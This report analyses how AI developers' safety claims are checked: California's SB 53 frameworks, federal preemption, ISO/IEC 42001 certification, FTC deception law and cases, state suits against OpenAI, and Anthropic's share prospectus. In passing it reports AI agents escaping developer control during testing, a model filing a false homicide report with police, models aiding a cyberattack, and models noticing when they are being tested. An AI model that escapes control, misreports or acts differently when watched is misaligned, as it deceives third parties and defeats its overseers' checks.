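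xAI shows what precision can cost. Its August 2025 framework contained a measurable rule on honesty: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but had it been, the attorney general would have had a far simpler case than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex. A lawyer at another company would notice that xAI could have avoided the embarrassment by leaving out the number.

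Google's framework gave the company more discretion. It commits Google to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied, and later said that it had run additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users had already been getting that model. SB 53 requires a new report on a substantially modified model, but it has each company describe its own criteria for deciding when a modification is substantial.

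A $1 million fine gives a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars little reason to make its safety framework vague. Its lawyers are probably more worried about subpoenas, employees' testimony, and a formal finding that the company broke its word, which would help anyone else who wanted to sue. A larger fine would make companies take their frameworks more seriously, but it would also give them a stronger reason to put less in them, unless the law also set minimum contents.

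There is little evidence of how the law has changed the way companies write their frameworks. The best evidence that it has made them vaguer is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for the law when it already had a more detailed policy. A month after the law took effect, OpenAI interpreted its own rule in a way that narrowed it, but OpenAI would say that the rule had always meant this. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is weak evidence, because the promise was in the voluntary document and Anthropic gave other reasons for removing it.

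There is also some evidence that the frameworks have become more detailed, since companies must now cover subjects that several of them used to skip, such as the risks of using a model internally. But the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, found that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain. SaferAI could apply its criteria to the frameworks that companies now designate for SB 53, which would help settle whether they have become vaguer.

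People who accept that the incentive exists disagree about the remedy. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is right not to prescribe standards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the technical rules, but she does not think the job must therefore fall to the companies. Her model is American accounting, in which a non-profit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. An equivalent for AI would need measures of risk that experts largely accept, and it is unclear whether these exist yet. But without outside standards, even legally required auditors would be checking companies against rules the companies wrote themselves.

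### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. SB 53 therefore remains in force. Under its own terms, it would give way to any federal law that preempts, or displaces, state rules on the same subject.

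The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without an act of Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

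Political and legal pressure can weaken or stop state AI laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one in May 2026 while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. Utah considered a bill much like SB 53 that would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill died in the senate.

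The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July, is a more serious threat because Congress does have the power to override state laws. Its original text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Two of those are the core of SB 53, though it is unclear whether "new" would spare a law already in force. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in November the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The revision's full text is not yet public. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, which probably makes Congress less likely to override SB 53 outright.

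Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the panel Keith covered that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. Companies are right to complain about this, but the complaint applies less to SB 53 than to most state laws because the law's main duties cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but it gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also lets the companies decide what the frameworks contain, so it has the same incentive problem.

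The European Union's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whatever they have promised. A Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they are doing so. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

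A company that signs the code gets simpler dealings with the regulator and more certainty about what will satisfy it, but not immunity. Meta, which refused to sign, must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Its refusal is therefore poor evidence that its models are more dangerous, and a rival's signature is only modest evidence of care. Signing does add something to a company's own policy, because outside experts drafted the code and the company cannot amend it.

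| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Source of the safety standard | The company's framework | The company's framework | The Act, with the code as one way to meet it |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

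A fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in revenue, which would hurt even OpenAI. The European Commission has only been able to impose such fines since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how strict it will be.

### What "we comply" tells a reader

A large developer that claims to comply with SB 53 is claiming that it has a public framework, has reported on each new model, and follows its own rules. The claim is somewhat credible because the law prohibits making it falsely without a reasonable basis. A company that lies about its compliance risks a penalty and a subpoena, and the law protects safety staff who report the lie. Before 2026, a company risked much less by making a similar false claim about a voluntary policy, so such claims were less credible.

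A company can truthfully claim to comply with SB 53 whether its own rules are strict or weak. One company could comply by stopping a release when a model crosses a strict threshold, and another by recording that it had considered the matter. A company can also make the claim without anyone outside having checked it. The state reviews incident reports, but SB 53 gives no agency the job of approving a framework or testing a model before release.

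A company can comply with SB 53 and still lose control of its AI agents. In February, OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. By November, it had told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both statements could be true, because an escape that hurts nobody does not necessarily violate the company's framework or count as a reportable incident.

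If a customer or journalist hears that a company complies, they can ask which document it is complying with and when that document last changed. For a particular model, it is useful to ask which threshold the company tested, what result would have stopped the release, and who decided that the model had passed. Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex only because the company had answered some of these questions.

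## Claims made to customers: certificates and advertising law

Business customers see a different set of safety documents from the frameworks that SB 53 governs. Most large AI vendors keep a trust page, where a buyer can look up the vendor's credentials and ask for the reports behind them. Anthropic's help page lists four credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies build on its models:

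- an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for managing information security
- SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accounting firm gives its opinion on security controls, either as designed on one date (Type I) or as they worked over several months (Type II)
- a "HIPAA-ready configuration", with a contract that American health-privacy law requires before a supplier handles medical records
- an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for managing AI

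Only the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is specifically about AI. The others are about protecting customers' data, which matters a great deal to a hospital or a bank but has little to do with how a model behaves.

### How certification works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles, routines and records an organisation uses to run part of its business. An organisation that follows the standard must adopt an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society. It must also audit itself, report the results to senior management and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing and information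 for users. The organisation must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it has adopted and justifies leaving any out.

A company that wants an ISO certificate hires a certification body, because ISO doesn't certify anyone itself. Careful buyers look for a certificate from an accredited body, meaning another organisation has checked the certifier's competence and impartiality. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had received its certificate from Schellman, a compliance firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board.

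Auditors usually start with the company's documents. They then interview staff and inspect a sample of records to see whether the company does what the documents say. They withhold the certificate until the company has dealt with any serious failure. They return at least once a year and repeat the full audit after three years. ISO did not publish its rules specifically for bodies that audit AI management systems until July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement.

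A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, lists the standard, the version of the statement of applicability and a term from October 2025 to October 2028, during which A-LIGN monitors the company. The certificate applies to the management system only "as defined by the scope". The scope statement lists the products, activities and sometimes offices that the auditors examined. A company with ten AI products could truthfully call itself certified with only one in scope.

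### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic's announcement says the certificate is for "our AI management system" and does not name a product. It describes the processes involved: policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems; testing and monitoring; information for users; and assigned roles and oversight. The help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products and directs users of the consumer versions of Claude to a separate article. *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in a public register run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, confirms the standard but does not name a product either.

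A buyer can therefore assume that the certificate relates to Claude for Work and the programming interface, but needs the scope statement to be sure. Anthropic offers the certificate through its trust portal. The buyer should check whether the scope includes training new models and testing them inside the company, because some of the most serious risks arise during that work.

Amazon's cloud division was more specific in public. In November 2024 it announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude; Q Business, an assistant for employees; and two tools that extract text from documents and speech. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages the services, so a customer who uses Claude through Bedrock can't treat it as an assessment of Claude.

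### A managed process and a tested model

ISO/IEC 42001 has no pass mark for a model. Under its control on testing, the organisation documents how it will check an AI system and what criteria it will use. The organisation also decides how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose two companies test how often their models help with a request for a dangerous pathogen. One will release a model only if it helps in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts, and the other allows up to 100 of 1,000. Both write down their limit, run the test, have a named executive sign the result, and investigate when a model exceeds the limit. An auditor might question a limit that contradicted the company's own risk assessment, but could otherwise certify both companies, even though one model might be a hundred times more likely to help.

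Anthropic is mostly careful about this in its announcement. It says the certificate gives "independent validation" that the company has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, which is roughly what an auditor examines. It also says it hopes the certificate will assure the public of its "strong commitment to AI safety", which no auditor measured. Other vendors go further. Anaplan, a business-planning software company, writes that any vendor can claim to be transparent and accountable, but that an audited system under the standard "actually proves those commitments".

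In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false report of a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic's certificate was still valid then, assuming the usual three-year cycle, so a customer can learn little from the certificate about what a model will do. The incident doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake. They can properly certify a company whose models sometimes fail, if it has a working process for noticing failures and acting on them, and whatever the model was doing may have been outside the certificate's scope.

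### NIST's guidance and Europe's unfinished standards

Vendors' trust pages often mention two other kinds of standard, which have a different legal effect.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It organises risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary guidance, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. A company that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" has normally made that judgement itself. However, a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some companies a legal defence if they substantially follow NIST's guidance.

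Harmonised standards in the European Union have much more legal force. If a company follows one, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence to rebut this. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards for the AI Act, but they missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft released for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. The two bodies then adopted faster procedures, hoping to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The presumption begins only when the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it had cited none for the AI Act by the end of 2025.

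| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it addresses | How an organisation manages AI | How an organisation handles AI risks | Whether a system or its developer meets the AI Act |
| Who checks | A certification body that the company hires | Usually only the company | The company or an approved body, depending on the product |
| Legal effect | None by itself | None by itself, though some laws refer to it | Presumption of conformity, once the Commission has cited the standard |

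An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't substitute for the missing European standards. The AI Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to protect people's health, safety and rights. A sound management system helps a company meet those requirements but doesn't establish that a particular product meets them.

### The case for certificates

To pass an audit, a company has to keep records, which make it harder to deny later that someone raised a concern. It also has to name the people responsible, which many safety statements don't do. Because auditors return, a certified company that abandons a documented process has to explain the change at the next visit or conceal it. OpenAI, by contrast, could neglect its 2023 computing pledge for ten months without anyone outside noticing.

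In 2005, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American factories certified under ISO 14001, a similar standard for managing environmental effects, cut their pollution more than comparable factories without certificates. ISO 14001 sets no limit on pollution either. Responsible Care, whose members polluted more, had no compulsory outside checks in the years that King and Lenox studied. The comparison suggests that repeated inspection helps even when inspectors examine only the process, though better-run factories may also have been more willing to seek certificates.

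Certifiers have a conflict of interest because the companies they inspect pay them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their plants polluted less. Accreditation provides some of this rechecking for ISO/IEC 42001, but the company still chooses and pays its certifier.

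A certificate is thus decent evidence that a developer has organised its work, and a buyer comparing two otherwise similar vendors would be right to prefer the certified one. The larger risk is that a salesperson describes the certificate as proof that the model is safe, a claim that American advertising law covers.

### When a claim to a customer is deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. It considers the overall impression, so a literally true claim can be deceptive. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower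 because it covers only catastrophic risk and has a good-faith exception.

The law allows puffery, which is vague praise of a seller's own product that customers recognise as opinion. A café can call its coffee the best in the world without a survey. But a seller who makes an objective claim must have a reasonable basis for it before making it, and one who guesses can break this rule even if the guess is right. How much evidence is enough depends on what would happen if the claim were false, what the evidence would cost, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement mentions a test, the seller must have at least that test as evidence.

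These rules apply to sales to companies as well as individuals. Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that many of the FTC's recent cases over exaggerated AI claims involve claims made to other businesses. The agency has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for other companies to use. A developer could therefore face a charge over a misleading safety leaflet it wrote for its resellers.

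The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, whose decisions are public but have no legal force. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* describes three of its recent reviews of AI advertising. Apple had described some features as "Available Now" before releasing them, Google's demonstration of Gemini implied smoother performance than the product may deliver, and Microsoft based productivity claims on users' perceptions rather than objective data. None of the three reviews was about safety, but a company could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake there by citing a survey of customers' trust in a model as evidence that the model is safe.

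### Four sentences an AI company might print

| Sentence | Could someone prove it false? | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| "We put safety first." | Hardly ever | None that everyone would accept |
| "Our models are among the safest available." | Perhaps, if the context points to a measure | Comparative tests |
| "Our AI is ISO/IEC 42001 certified." | Yes | The certificate and its scope |
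| "Independently tested before every release." | Yes | One release without an outside test |

If a leaked memo showed managers overruling their safety staff to meet a launch date, the claim "We put safety first" would look hypocritical. The company could still answer that it had weighed the staff's warning and disagreed. A court would probably treat the claim as puffery, though a regulator might cite it as contributing to a more specific misleading impression.

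If a company prints "among the safest" above a chart of test results, customers will reasonably take it as a claim about those results, even though the phrase sounds vague on its own. The company therefore needs evidence that the comparison is fair.

"Our AI is ISO/IEC 42001 certified" may be the riskiest of the four in practice. A certificate under the standard covers a management system, so the sentence is loosely worded even for a company that holds one, and many customers would take it to mean that someone had tested the model. The FTC's guides on environmental marketing warn that a seal with no stated basis is likely to suggest a broad environmental benefit, and that a seller with a third party's certificate still needs evidence for whatever the seal conveys. The guides don't apply to AI, but their reasoning is easy to extend to it. "Schellman has certified the management system for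 these products" would be much safer.

"Independently tested before every release" is the easiest claim to challenge, because a single exception disproves it. A reasonable customer might also feel misled by "independently" or "tested" if an outside group had two days with an earlier version of the model, and the company paid for the work and could suppress the findings.

In a statement to reporters about a lawsuit in October 2026, OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages into ChatGPT "that many other AI products lack". "Industry-leading" is probably puffery. The claim that many other products lack these protections is a factual comparison that someone could check product by product, though a court might not treat a press statement about a lawsuit as advertising.

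Promises about the future are harder to challenge. Fleischaker observes that describing a plan can carry a different risk from claiming a present ability. The FTC has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception, partly because customers rely on the promise when they hand over their data. It would be harder to show that OpenAI's computing pledge affected anyone's decision to subscribe to ChatGPT, so a deception claim might fail the test of materiality. The case against Anthropic's promise to pause would be somewhat stronger because the company markets itself as cautious, but the policy containing that promise always allowed Anthropic to revise it.

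Like SB 53, advertising law therefore rewards vague wording. But it also makes exact claims more credible, because they are riskier for a company that can't support them.

### Enforcement from 2024 to 2026

Evolv Technologies sold scanners to schools and said that its AI would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons and flagged harmless items. In one case, a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that a scanner had missed. When the school raised the sensitivity, about half of the alarms were false. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection and let certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not whether its system was useful. That is legally correct, but it does little to help a school that relied on the marketing.

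A week later the FTC announced a case against IntelliVision, which sold facial-recognition software. The company claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias", and had been trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC, the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Its algorithms were not among the 100 best in NIST's tests, and their error rates differed between demographic groups. The order forbids such claims about accuracy or bias unless the company has competent and reliable tests to support them. The FTC could check "one of the highest" against NIST's rankings, but in a market without such rankings the phrase might have passed as puffery.

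The FTC brought or completed several relevant cases in 2025:

- *accessiBe* claimed that its AI tool could make any website meet the main accessibility guidelines for disabled users. The FTC alleged that the tool failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and images. The company agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making the claim without evidence.
- *DoNotPay* advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order required $193,000, a notice to past subscribers and evidence for any similar claim.
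- *Workado* sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed 98% accuracy. Independent testing put it at 53% on general writing, little better than a coin toss. The order requires evidence for accuracy claims, a notice to customers and several years of compliance reports, but no payment.
- *GoDaddy*, which hosts websites, told customers that it took reasonable security measures. The FTC alleged that it lacked basic ones and had suffered several breaches. The order requires a security programme and an outside assessment every two years. This case was not about AI, but it is a close model for one about a developer's safeguards.

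Fleischaker counts more than a dozen cases that the FTC started in 2025 over exaggerated AI claims. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 to settle allegations that they deceived customers about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". That case was about whether the service did what the firms claimed, not whether it was safe.

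The payments are small because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Once a company is under an order, it can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation of that order, so the order matters more than the payment.

In the cases about accuracy and bias, the FTC could compare a specific claim with a test result. A claim that a frontier model is safe is harder to litigate, because there is no equivalent of NIST's face-recognition rankings for determining whether a model is "safe", and the developer holds most of the evidence. A claim about the developer's conduct, such as that it tested a model before release, would be easier to disprove.

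### State lawsuits over ChatGPT

Several states have tried to make such a case against OpenAI under their own consumer-protection laws. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while aggressively marketing ChatGPT.

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, they also say the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want financial penalties and changes to OpenAI's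 safety practices, and that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until there are more safeguards.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and said it would keep adding protections. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections and parental controls. The launch may help the company show what the product is like now, but it does less to answer claims about what OpenAI told parents earlier.

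The states' case about testing will depend on the exact words OpenAI used. If it said only that it tests its models, it can produce the tests, and experts disagree about what counts as "adequate". If it described a particular test or safeguard that it had skipped, the states would have a case much like the one against Workado. Internal warnings could also matter, because a company that knows of a serious danger can deceive customers by leaving it out of an otherwise accurate description.

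### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports by two television networks, says the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. The FTC has not said which products or statements it is examining. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also includes METR, a non-profit research group that both companies have used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents.

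Infobae traces the FTC investigation to incidents reported since July. But Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that it started before 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The incidents probably widened an existing inquiry.

The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, on 14 October. Each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). With both the marketing materials and the security documents, the FTC can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. This matters because a security failure doesn't by itself make a company's advertising deceptive.

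On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company made its share prospectus public. In it, Anthropic warned of disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi (2026) writes in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the focus on Anthropic appears to confirm this. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, so it's hard to tell whether the agency is treating Anthropic differently. Whether shareholders could sue over the same safety claims depends on securities law.

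Like David Sacks, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson accuses AI companies of spreading panic to win rules that would hold back smaller competitors, Walker reports. He has also said that logs from the incidents show AI systems following instructions and not acting on their own, according to Infobae. If he is right, a company would find it harder to blame an unpredictable machine, and its warnings about rogue AI might look exaggerated. The FTC could in principle examine both claims that a product is safe and claims that the technology is dangerous.

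The FTC takes an unusual view of deception in its proposed policy statement of July 2026. It warns that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer that changed a model to satisfy a state's rules on discrimination might have to defend the change to the federal government, or at least tell customers about it.

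By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company and given no date for the testimony. If it does sue, it may not have to prove that any safety claim was false. Section 5 also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC could argue that releasing or testing a model without proper safeguards was unfair. A court could decide such a case without ruling on anything the company had told its customers.

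## Claims made to investors: Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. It had made its earlier safety claims mainly to customers, governments and recruits, who can recover little if a claim is false. But under American law, investors can sue for their losses if a prospectus misleads them.

### Why a prospectus differs from a blog post

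A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus is the part written for investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, which gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic files S-1 with US SEC for proposed Nasdaq IPO*, a company can't sell the shares until the statement takes effect. SEC staff can ask for clearer disclosure, but they don't vouch for what the company says.

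The Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for any materially false claim in the registration statement, and for leaving out a material fact if that makes the rest misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares, who have to show that they checked the claims with reasonable care.

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose it had hidden a serious danger and the shares fell to $50 when the truth came out. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could attribute to something else. By comparison, the highest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

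Investors sue over risks a company left out and claims that proved false, but hardly ever over a warning that proved too gloomy. Lawyers drafting a prospectus therefore list every risk they can think of and promise very little. They also prefer to state opinions rather than facts. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can still mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it.

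### The warnings about catastrophe

Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, used only 38 pages to describe its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

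Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or let it operate with great autonomy. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledged this concern inside its own organisation. The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

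Several of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to know whether its models are safe. The models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a September draft in which Anthropic called models' possible awareness of being tested a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments.

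NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described decisions to release a model as judgement calls. The company said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. These statements fit the current Responsible Scaling Policy but would have been much harder to reconcile with the 2023 version's promise to pause.

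Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 as an example of unintended results from AI autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If it had warned only that its models could one day enter other organisations' systems, it would have risked a lawsuit from investors. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Facebook for describing misuse of its users' data as something that might happen when it already had.

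Anthropic also presented one of these dangers as a commercial strength. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, it told investors about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The risk section warned that this same use of AI in its research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, calls this self-improvement the core business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it.

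### Four public claims beside the filed ones

| Subject | What Anthropic or its founders told the public | What Anthropic told investors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25% | Advanced AI could pose existential risks | Narrows: repeats the danger, apparently without a number |
| Safety and sales | Businesses want models that are easy to control and understand | Anthropic believes the market will reward safety, but the returns are unclear | Narrows: a fact about customers becomes a belief |
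| Slowing down | The industry should slow down; later, "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" | Anthropic will not slow down alone | Repeats the call to the industry; narrower than the later promise |
| Control of the board | The founders are ceding control to outside experts | A trust elects most directors, but founders and employees together can overrule it | Narrows |

None of the four is an outright withdrawal. Anthropic withdrew its best-known commitment, the 2023 promise to pause, eight months before it published the prospectus.

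The prospectus omits Amodei's 10–25% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, probably more because of lawyers' caution than because of his own views. The estimate is a personal guess that nobody can test, and a company would gain nothing by endorsing it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also downplayed the danger "quite a lot", mentioning extinction only briefly and treating misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and that it downplayed its willingness to pay for safety.

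The claim about sales predates the prospectus. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites Amodei's view that the company's commercial success followed from its goal of building safe AI. In the September draft, Anthropic wrote only that it believed "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems. It called safety work "resource-intensive", according to Wang and Soni, but did not disclose how much it spent on that work. Anthropic had said separately that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July.

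Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the October filing that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned of a "political backlash" against its safety positions. These warnings gave investors reasons to doubt that safety will win Anthropic more business than it loses the company. It still might, but investors received no figures with which to judge this.

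### Slowing down, alone or with others

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Ten days later, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

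Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»*, in Arabic, reports that Anthropic told investors it might slow or stop development if the risks exceeded the available safeguards. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic reserved the right to stop without promising to use it. The position in its current Responsible Scaling Policy is much the same.

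On the day the shares began trading, Amodei went further in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Many people would have taken this as a promise to fall behind careless rivals if necessary, which Anthropic did not make in the prospectus, on Mowshowitz's reading. Amodei may have meant only that Anthropic would finish its tests before each release.

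Investors can also sue over statements made outside a prospectus, including blog posts and speeches, but they generally have to show that the company intended to deceive them or was reckless. Amodei's listing-day promise therefore carries some legal risk, though less than it would have in the prospectus.

The financial pages are better evidence of how Anthropic might behave than either statement. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. The filing, as amended on 2 November, shows that Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). Some of these contracts may be cancellable, but $69.8 billion is due within a year.

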